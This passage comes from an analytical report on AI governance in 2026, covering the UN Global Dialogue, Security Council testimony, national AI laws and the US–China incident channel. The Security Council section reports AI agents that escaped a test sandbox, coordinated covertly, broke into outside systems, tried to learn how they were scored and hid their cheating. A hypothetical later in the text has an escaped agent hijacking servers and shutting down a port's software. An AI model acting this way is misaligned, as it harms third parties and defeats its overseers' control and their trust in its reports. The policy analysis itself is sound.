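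Some of the proposals were more specific. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety, a training network and a Global Fund for AI. Participants also discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing efforts to govern AI instead of adding another regulator. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports that Costa Rica wanted countries to agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable categories of risk and compatible ways of reporting accidents. This would be useful because combined reports are of little use if one country counts a chatbot's dangerous medical advice as an "incident" and another doesn't.

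*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion that specialists held two weeks later. More than one of them thought the Geneva talks had given developing countries their first real chance to influence global AI governance, while others found the talks too abstract.

### Why governments put capacity first

Before the meeting, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the Dialogue should cover. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency, reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Capacity-building means helping countries obtain the computers, data, skills and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics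 and campaigners, put safety first.

ITU doesn't explain the difference, but it is probably because most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. A minister in Senegal can do little about how a company in California trains its next model, but can ask other countries for computing power and places in training programs. The developing countries' bloc, which includes more than two-thirds of UN members, had already called capacity-building a core priority when the Assembly created the Dialogue. The resolution encouraged this emphasis by linking the Dialogue to development goals and closing digital divides.

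Campaigners and academics can concentrate on preventing harm because they don't have to provide a country with data centres. In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, for example, campaigners ask for bans on mass biometric surveillance and on AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats.

Capacity-building and safety overlap more than the ranking suggests. The panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little training data. It cites a system that translated "intravenous antibiotics" into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, as "intravenous insecticides". A country needs people who can find such errors before its hospitals start using the software, and training them would improve both capacity and safety. But governments could instead spend capacity money on adopting AI faster, with no extra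 testing. A promise of "capacity-building" therefore does little for safety unless it specifies how the money will be spent.

### What is due in New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The panel should have its first full report ready to inform the discussion.

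These co-chairs have a harder job than their predecessors because the resolution requires them to consult governments and agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. Governments will therefore have to accept some shared wording, though it still won't bind them. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

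The Assembly may also use that review to decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The resolution calls for a Dialogue every year but schedules only the first two. More than 500 of the submissions included requests to continue the process, and the Assembly can extend it without American consent. Guterres's term will have ended by the time of the review, and Chatham House warns that his successor could neglect the Dialogue, though not abolish it.

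### Who regulates AI developers now

Governments acting outside the UN already impose binding duties on AI developers, so AI development is not unchecked even though the UN is weak.

The most extensive rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever the company is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU has delayed the Act's duties for "high-risk" uses by 16 months. These uses include software that screens job applicants.

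The US federal government relies on a voluntary scheme in which developers give it access to some models up to 30 days before release. State laws are stricter. California requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of such a company's revenue, so the deadline may matter more than the fine. China has its own binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.

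In June 2026 the US Commerce Department abruptly used export controls to make Anthropic, a leading American developer, switch off two of its models worldwide. Tucker and colleagues criticise the order because officials imposed it and lifted it 18 days later at their own discretion. The order still shows that a government can stop a frontier model from operating worldwide without the UN's help.

Checks on AI developers come from governments, which can regulate those that are based in their territory or want to sell there. A stronger UN would not have had more power over these developers. The General Assembly can't bind companies, however much money it has. Only the Security Council could order states to restrict AI, and the United States and China, which host about 90% of the computing power in the panel's figures, could each veto such an order.

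### What these laws leave uncovered

The EU law exempts military and national security uses, and the Assembly also kept its panel and Dialogue out of military AI, so none of them covers the systems that could matter most in a war between great powers. National and state laws also do little about competition between countries. California can make a company publish its safety plan, but it can't assure Washington that a Chinese developer is taking the same precautions, or Beijing that an American one is.

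Countries without AI industries get some protection from other countries' laws, since a developer that fixes a dangerous fault for European customers will usually fix it for everyone. But European regulators have no duty to look for faults that appear only in Tigrinya or in a mobile payment system in East Africa. Developers send their incident reports to authorities in Brussels or Sacramento, not to the health ministries of other countries where people use their models.

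Such countries can pass similar laws, but a developer can respond by leaving a small market, which would hurt the country more than the company. Abandoning the EU market would be harder. A regional bloc could have more bargaining power than any of its members, and Chatham House recommends such coalitions for both regulation and shared computing.

The June order cut off foreign customers of the two Anthropic models for 18 days, and their governments had no say in the decision. Nobody can remotely switch off a downloadable model, but its developer can't stop people from removing the safeguards. A country that depends on foreign AI has to choose between these risks.

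The UN is more useful for helping countries left out of AI governance than for restraining the leading developers. The panel cites an estimate that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The Dialogue includes them, and the panel gives them a free assessment they could not have produced themselves. They also need people who can test models in their own languages and investigate accidents, which takes money every year. Guterres's proposed fund would have to raise that money from governments that are already cutting their contributions to the UN's relief agencies.

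## The Security Council and the risk of losing control of AI

The UN's scientific panel warned on 1 July 2026 that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI systems. That same month, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, was testing the hacking ability of its AI *agents*, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. The agents escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models.

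*UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, or about one every 25 seconds. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

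OpenAI designed the test and decided how securely to isolate it, but the test harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software components, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outside systems during similar tests. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia can investigate an intrusion from abroad after it happens, but it does not supervise the tests that companies run in California.

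The agents in July clearly acted against their operator's intentions. Their attack is evidence that a leading developer's precautions can fail for several days, harming someone else. Because the attack ended, it is not evidence that an AI system can permanently escape its operator's control.

### How AI reached the Council's agenda

Britain held the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, with Secretary of State Antony Blinken expected in the chair. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) also lists two informal meetings, one in December 2023 on hate speech and disinformation and one in April 2025 on trustworthy AI. South Korea then convened a high-level debate in September 2025, where António Guterres gave the Council four priorities: human control over the use of force, coherent regulation,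 reliable information in conflicts, and help for countries that lack AI. He did not list losing control of AI systems as a separate priority. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's panel, raised that risk instead, warning that AI might one day operate "irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to an automatic UN transcript.

On 31 December 2025 four of the Security Council's 15 members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and international security. France was the only permanent member among them. According to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, they promised to keep following the subject and said that any use of AI must comply with international law, but took no position on how to govern it. Stimson thinks this ambiguity is useful because it lets interested members monitor the risks without first settling who has jurisdiction. It also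 means the statement commits its signatories to very little. Stimson attributes the cautious wording to disagreement among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

That disagreement can also delay texts on other subjects. In September 2026 Council members negotiated their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, and the talks were reportedly tense, partly because of new language on technology (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

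### The testimony of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency that month and used it to call the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting. France argued that AI makes *dual-use* expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, which would bring frontier AI within the Council's responsibility for international security. This argument works well for misuse, since the Council has dealt with chemical and biological weapons for decades, but less well for loss of control, the meeting's other subject, because a laboratory accident has no aggressor for the Council to restrain.

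Bengio spoke first. He said that AI agents had broken out of their test environments that summer, worked together on cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He told the Council that a person who did the same would have committed crimes. He acknowledged that many people suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger as a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence. His reply is convincing about the July attack, because Hugging Face was the victim and published its own record of what happened. But these incidents don't fully support his claim that the dangers are "real and imminent". They show that current agents sometimes evade their operators, but not how soon an AI system could do so permanently.

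Bengio rejected AI companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He called for governments to license frontier AI. He also wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements that promote AI that is safe by design.

Any one company could slow down tomorrow, but it is less clear that the whole field would slow down as a result. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to give independent evaluators complete access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk publicly supported him, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). If rivals say they want to slow down and none does, they may be insincere, or each may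 be unwilling to slow down without assurance that the others will too. Outside checks would help in either case, by exposing the insincere companies and reassuring the rest.

Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, monitored and aligned with people's intentions. He asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new vulnerabilities. He added that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). His standard of evidence is demanding, and OpenAI's test in July would be hard to reconcile with it. Much depends on who judges the evidence, and at present that is mostly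 the developer.

Amodei warned of the misuse of AI to make biological weapons and of a loss of control if AI improves faster than its developers can manage. He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for dangerous behaviour, a notification system for serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he balanced these warnings by citing a discovery by his company that might lead to a new method of gene editing.

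Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked for mandatory sharing of the full records of what AI agents do, so that outsiders can learn from attacks like the one on his company. He thought the greatest danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders and between a few countries and everyone else, and he warned against science-fiction imagery that frightens people. His remedy was more open-source AI, which would suit his company, since it hosts open models, and would help defenders who can't afford the best commercial systems. But a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so openness could make a loss of control harder to reverse.

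All four witnesses wanted companies to report or disclose incidents in some common way, which may be the most useful thing they said. A company that reports honestly looks worse than a competitor that keeps quiet, so a voluntary system puts honest companies at a disadvantage unless everyone joins. The witnesses disagreed more about how much power anyone should have over the companies. Licensing would let an authority refuse permission for a dangerous model, whereas none of the executives' reported proposals would give anyone the power to refuse their companies permission for anything.

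France had invited DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers, but no Chinese company appears in the accounts of the testimony. The Council therefore heard much about how American companies saw the risks but nothing from their main competitors.

### What the other permanent members wanted

Barrot told the Council that people's ability to understand, evaluate and control AI's risks must keep pace with its capabilities, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. He urged governments to write common rules within the UN and create a global governance system. But France is also a competitor. The day before, President Macron had told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, and be able to audit the models it uses (Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)).

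In 2026, Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must make sure AI is safe and its developers are transparent, and that countries would get its full benefits only with regulation. A year earlier, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon" (*We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*) and, according to the United Nations, offered "resilience" as the way forward. Resilience means coping with whatever companies build, while the 2026 speech put more weight on influencing what they build. Influencing them is harder for Britain because most of the companies are American.

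China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to international oversight within the UN. China has been similarly cautious in practice. Before the Assembly opened, more than 20 leaders, most of them European, called for binding safety measures for advanced AI, and neither China nor the United States supported the call. China also risks little by speaking warmly of UN oversight as long as it expects the United States to block it. Its real position will be clearer if a proposal ever requires inspectors to visit Chinese data centres.

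Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI but said that each state should decide on its own controls. Russia wanted international dialogue to take place between governments and work by consensus, which would give every participant a veto, as it does in the talks on autonomous weapons. For different reasons, Russia and the United States both told the Council that national governments should keep the power to decide.

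### The American case against global governance

President Trump had set out the American position a day earlier. He told the Assembly that his government would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and compared people who fear that AI will kill everyone to those who warn about global warming, but he promised to watch the technology closely. At the Council, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that fast progress was no reason to pause. He added that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* had praised him for telling the Council much the same in September 2025.

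The argument for this position is better than the phrase "globalist scheme" suggests. A body that could license frontier AI would control something of enormous economic and military value. If it were part of the UN, governments that use AI to censor and watch their citizens would share that control, and no electorate could remove the officials who exercised it. If it approved a dangerous method or banned a safe one, every country would suffer. When Europe, California and China regulate separately, each can at least compare its results with the others'.

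A common rule might also restrain the United States more than its rivals. American developers work under the scrutiny of courts, journalists and employees who speak out, and the July attack became public within weeks. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn about a similar accident in a Chinese military laboratory, and if they did, China could veto any penalty. A government that accepts a limit on those terms gives up part of its lead in exchange for a promise it cannot check. The limit would also make patients wait longer for treatments that AI might have discovered. Washington can also point out that it already has the power to stop an American model and used that power against Anthropic in June without asking anyone.

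The worry about drift is also reasonable. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, supports a larger role for the Council and welcomes the process that Kratsios fears. It argues that when governments keep repeating phrases such as "meaningful human control", they help to form customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, and make an eventual treaty more likely. A state that objects consistently while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it, so Washington has a legal reason to object at every meeting.

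These points make a strong case against a UN body that licenses AI, but a much weaker one against a shared definition of an incident or a common test, since neither gives the UN any power over an American company. The argument about unequal compliance is really a reason to develop verification, as Amodei proposed. The argument about accountability is also incomplete, because Australians cannot vote out the American officials who decide how OpenAI must run its tests, even though an American company's agent got into an Australian government database.

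American policy could also change. The United States made AI the main event of its Council presidency in December 2024, nine months before Kratsios first went to the Council to reject UN authority over the technology.

### What Guterres proposed in November

Guterres returned to the subject on 24 November 2026, in a Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. This time he put frontier AI near the top of his list. He asked governments to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He also wanted a multilateral framework for managing the risks, with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He urged countries to establish the safeguards within a year (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations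 to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)). He had about five weeks left in office, so an unnamed successor would have to meet that deadline.

The three parts of his proposal depend on one another. Suppose the baseline is that an agent should escape from its test environment in fewer than one run in 1,000. A company might run its agent 100 times, see no escapes and conclude that it meets the baseline. But an agent that escapes once in every 1,000 runs on average would still have about a 90% chance of passing. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 runs without an escape. Governments therefore have to agree on the test as well as the baseline, and somebody independent has to check that the company ran the test properly and that the agent did not behave well only because it had noticed it was in a test.

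Guterres wanted AI companies to be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology. Aviation is the most helpful comparison. A UN agency sets common standards for aircraft safety, but national regulators certify the aircraft and can ground them, and governments can notify the agency when their rules differ. A similar arrangement for AI would meet part of the American objection, because no global body would license anything. The United States would still have to accept common standards, and AI mostly lacks the commercial incentive that aviation had. An airline cannot fly to countries that distrust its safety certificates, whereas people can use an AI model across a border unless a government blocks it.

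### Resolution 1540 and the veto

The Council has the legal power to order much of this, because the Charter gives it wide discretion to decide what counts as a threat to international peace. The threat doesn't have to come from an aggressor. In 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though it did not impose binding measures. An AI system spreading out of control could presumably qualify by the same reasoning. *Aware but Unwired* calls the Council's thinking on this point underdeveloped and recommends working it out before an emergency.

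Resolution 1540 is the nearest precedent for permanent rules. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. It prohibits all states from helping non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must make such activity a crime, keep dangerous materials secure and control their export. A committee of Council members reviews what governments have done, but it cannot punish them.

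Most Council decisions concern a particular country or war. Resolution 1540, like the counter-terrorism resolution the Council passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, set general rules with no end date. Some governments, including India's, complained that 15 states were legislating for everyone else. But it had an advantage over a treaty, which binds only the states that join and can take years to negotiate.

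A similar resolution on AI could require every state to have laws that make frontier developers secure their test environments, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents quickly. Each government would write its own law, as under resolution 1540, and the Council would give orders only to states, not to companies. If such a resolution had been in force in July, American law would have required OpenAI to take precautions and report the attack, and a Council committee would have had the right to ask whether that law was adequate. The resolution itself would not have stopped the agents, although better precautions might have.

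Amodei's narrow agreement on biological weapons partly exists already. A 1972 treaty bans states from developing them, and resolution 1540 requires states to prohibit non-state actors from doing so, whether or not they use AI. A new resolution could also require states to make AI developers prevent their models from helping anyone develop these weapons. All five permanent members would benefit from keeping such help away from terrorists, so this is the AI resolution with the best chance of passing. Downloadable models could still be an obstacle, because users can remove their safeguards. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot both publish such models, and China might not want a rule that made them stop.

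Loss of control is a much harder subject for the Council. Resolution 1540 was aimed at smugglers and terrorists, whom no permanent member wanted to protect, and the United States led the effort to pass it. A resolution on frontier AI would mainly regulate American and Chinese companies, including some of the most valuable in each country. Either government could veto the resolution, and later any sanctions for breaking it. Russia, which prefers national controls, might also veto it. The resolution could pass only if the American and Chinese governments agreed to it, and in that case they could regulate their own companies without waiting for the Council. The Council could still extend the duty to other countries, which would matter if strict rules in one country led developers to move to another.

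### What the meetings changed

No account of the September meeting reports a resolution or an agreed statement. The Council did gain a small informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which first met on 18 November (Global Issues). *Aware but Unwired* had listed the lack of regular access to technical expertise as one of five gaps in the Council's work on AI, and the group may help to fill it. The report had also concluded that the permanent members did not agree enough to create a formal body. An informal group avoids that problem, but it has no power to give orders.

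The testimony may be useful elsewhere. Altman has told 15 governments that companies should not build systems they cannot show to be safe, and a legislator or a judge can quote this back to OpenAI. He could have said it to the US Senate, but senators represent only Americans. The Council let governments of countries without frontier developers hear the heads of these companies directly and put their own views on the record. The Council did much less to establish the facts, most of which came from OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR.

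The idea that repeated debates create law needs qualification. The International Court of Justice has held that a practice becomes binding custom only if it includes the states whose interests it especially affects. For frontier AI, those states are surely the United States and China, and one of them objects openly. The debates may still influence other governments' laws, but more slowly and less certainly.

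Governments are paying attention to AI. It came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's General Debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. But mentioning AI commits a leader to almost nothing, and the speakers wanted very different things. The 128 presumably include Trump, who mentioned AI to reject international control of it. The count measures how many governments think AI matters to them, not whether they can affect what OpenAI or DeepSeek does next.

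Bodies outside the UN did more about the incidents themselves. The United States and China agreed on a channel for AI incidents within days of the September meeting, but bilaterally and at a summit already planned. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A California court can make OpenAI hand over documents or pay damages, and no other country can veto its judgment.

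## The US–China agreement on AI incidents

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced an agreement that sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of advanced AI and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. The agreement takes up three sentences in each government's account of the visit. The two countries host most of the world's known AI computing power, so if they could manage the dangers between themselves, the UN's weakness would matter much less.

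### What the two governments agreed

On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). A group of American and Chinese security experts had just warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network or launched a military cyber operation, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

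The White House published its account of the agreement late on 25 September, and China published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The two accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The American text, which Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The Americans promised the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese "in November 2026". China also reported that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

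*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other. The agreement doesn't limit either country's AI or include verification, so it is not arms control. In Fearon's terms, it might prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but it does not address the commitment problem.

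### What the agreement leaves open

Neither text defines "incident". Bessent's original wording covered only incidents that threaten national security, so the best-known cases of 2026 might not have qualified. Washington could reasonably have called the July attack on Hugging Face a domestic matter, although Chinese developers publish models on its platform. The intrusion into an Australian government database threatened neither the United States nor China.

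EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not said who will staff the channel or what either should do after an alert. They also have not said what an alert must contain. A government can report only the incidents it knows about, and California's 15-day rule has developers report serious incidents to the state, not to the Treasury in Washington. Unless the company disclosed an American accident sooner, Chinese officials might learn of it from damage to their own computers.

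The contents of an alert matter because a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. Suppose Washington thinks an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and Beijing then says it was an accident. If Beijing would say this after every accident and after half of its attacks, the chance that this was an attack falls only from 50% to 33%. If the message must also include full records of what the AI agent did, and Beijing could fake those convincingly after only one attack in ten, the chance falls to about 9%.

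Full records would also show a rival how the agent worked, so neither government will readily share them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information. That is realistic, but such information will usually be less persuasive than full records.

The September agreement promises only an exchange of views and a way to send alerts. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a fuller arrangement with shared definitions, routine information exchanges, notification procedures, and a joint review after each incident.

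### Earlier talks and unanswered calls

American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides held no second round before President Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This required little change from either country, since neither had announced any plan to give AI that decision, but it is still the clearest limit on military AI that the two have put in writing.

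Crisis lines between the United States and China have a poor record. The two governments announced a presidential telephone link in 1998 and agreed on a defence link in 2008, according to War on the Rocks. But in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister would not take a call from the American defence secretary. Chinese officials have long suspected that such lines make American forces bolder near China's coast. An AI channel might work better, because the government calling would often be explaining an incident its own AI had caused.

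Godek and Elmgren want to model the AI dialogue on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea, which also date from 1998. Those talks have lasted, but China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They did not resume until April 2024. If China treated the AI channel the same way, the channel would close during the kind of crisis in which it would be useful.

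### The Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep human judgment in command, and set up the direct channel for alerts, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not include such an agenda.

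Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation. Wanting guardrails with China is consistent with opposing global rules, but it is hard to tell what the guardrails are.

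Bessent made the most important claim the next day, in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a much narrower promise. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would break a rule about all military decisions but not one about major actions. The word "involved" is also weak, since it would cover an officer who approves a target every few seconds.

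Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's account of the conversation may be accurate, but without a text neither government can hold the other to it, and their officials may remember different promises. The disagreement in September over what to call AI shows how easily that can happen. A year earlier, the United States had voted in a General Assembly committee against a resolution on keeping people in control of nuclear weapons, so it seems more willing to make this kind of promise to China than to the UN.

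It is unclear whether officials have met for the dialogue. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange. The presidents' conversation two days later could count as the promised exchange, but press accounts of the summit do not describe officials comparing tests or agreeing on what an incident is. The leaders have another chance in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

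### Chip controls and the commitment problem

A new American rule on AI chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese developers could rent machines containing those chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it could no longer rent any of these chips abroad. American negotiators had kept chip controls out of the September talks on AI, although China has consistently wanted to reopen the subject.

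A government can sensibly hold back a rival's technology and still agree to warn it of accidents. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, during an arms race. In the same interview, Bessent said that competition would not affect the agreement on human control, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

However, chip controls may worsen the commitment problem by giving China more reason to act before it falls far behind, perhaps by sabotaging data centres or pressuring Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. A telephone call would not remove that motive. Supporters of the controls can reply that a secure lead gives American developers time to be careful, and that China would be more dangerous if it caught up. They may be right, but nothing in the September agreement obliges American developers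 to use the time that way, and China cannot check whether they do.

### The case for leaving AI to two governments

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the newsletter logogram, argues for a bilateral channel because the two countries lead in frontier AI and a small group has fewer competing agendas. Two governments can agree on a definition in a few meetings, whereas the 128 parties to the UN's weapons talks took more than a decade to describe an autonomous weapon. A government may also be willing to tell one rival, but not 192 other states, about an embarrassing accident. An expert interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) says China has tended to use bilateral channels for private, substantive exchanges and multilateral forums for publicity.

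The argument for a bilateral agreement is strongest for preventing a war between the United States and China. The two governments can tell each other that an attack was an accident without any other government's consent. They could also regulate their own frontier AI developers without waiting for the UN.

Computing power is a better guide to who can train frontier models than to who can use them. If a criminal group in a third country carried out an attack by running a downloadable Chinese model on rented machines, the Chinese government might not know about the attack and so could not report it. The US and Chinese governments are well placed to stop their companies from publishing the most dangerous models, but after publication they would need help from police and network operators in many other countries.

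The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Bessent said in his November speech that their relationship now defines relations between their countries. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, is more hopeful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) quotes him as seeing the September agreements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". That would take permanent staff and regular meetings, which the AI channel does not yet appear to have. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor could drop the channel without breaking any treaty. A country can also abandon a multilateral agreement, as the Iran nuclear deal showed, but the other parties can keep it running for a while.

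Neither side can check what the other reports. If the United States reports three incidents in a year and China reports none, China may have safer laboratories or it may be hiding its accidents. A different bilateral agreement could allow inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union eventually inspected each other's missile bases without the UN. No UN body inspects AI laboratories today, so making the same promises through the UN would not make them easier to verify.

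### An accident in a third country

A hypothetical case shows what the channel could and could not do for other countries. Suppose an AI agent escapes while a Chinese company is testing it. To get more computing power, it hijacks servers in Virginia and uses them to break into a data centre near Jakarta. There it shuts down other programs, including the software that runs Indonesia's largest port, to free up machines. Ships cannot unload for four days. Indonesian investigators trace the intrusion to Virginia and suspect the Americans.

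If the channel worked, China would tell the United States within hours that the agent had escaped, and American engineers could remove it from the servers in Virginia. That would prevent a dangerous misunderstanding between the two powers. But the September texts would not oblige either of them to tell Indonesia. China would want to protect its company. The United States could clear its name only by revealing what China had told it in confidence, and China might then be less willing to send the next alert.

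| What the case requires | US–China channel | Multilateral forum |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing American retaliation against China | Good, if China calls quickly | Probably too slow |
| Warning Indonesia while the agent is active | Only if one of the two passes the alert on | Possible, if members have a duty to warn |
| An account of the cause that Indonesia can trust | Unlikely | Possible, if China releases the agent's records |
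| Compensation for the port | None | Could agree on rules, but could not make China pay |

Governments have already created a duty to warn other countries of nuclear accidents. After the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet Union told other countries nothing for two days, until a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention that requires a state to notify, directly or through the agency, any country that such an accident might affect. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed it during the Cold War. The convention did not need a Security Council vote, and it gave nobody the power to close a reactor.

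A similar convention for AI would require China to warn Indonesia and every other country whose networks the agent might reach. It would be harder to enforce, because an agent might sit unnoticed in a foreign network for months, whereas fallout sets off detectors abroad within days. Indonesia would also need staff who could act on the warning. But the convention could build on a directory the UN has run since 2024, which lists officials whom governments can contact about serious cyber incidents. More than 100 states have joined.

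The United States might call even this convention a drift towards global governance, and without the US and China it would not cover most frontier developers. The US–China talks could still help other countries if the two governments agreed on a workable definition of an incident and published it, because those countries could then adopt it in their own laws and warnings.

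## Rival AI groupings led by China and the United States

The US–China channel for AI incidents leaves out countries such as Indonesia, but both powers have been recruiting such countries into their own groups outside the UN. In July 2026 Indonesia and 28 other states signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Chinese project headquartered in Shanghai. Three weeks earlier, nine countries and the European Union had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs.

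### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

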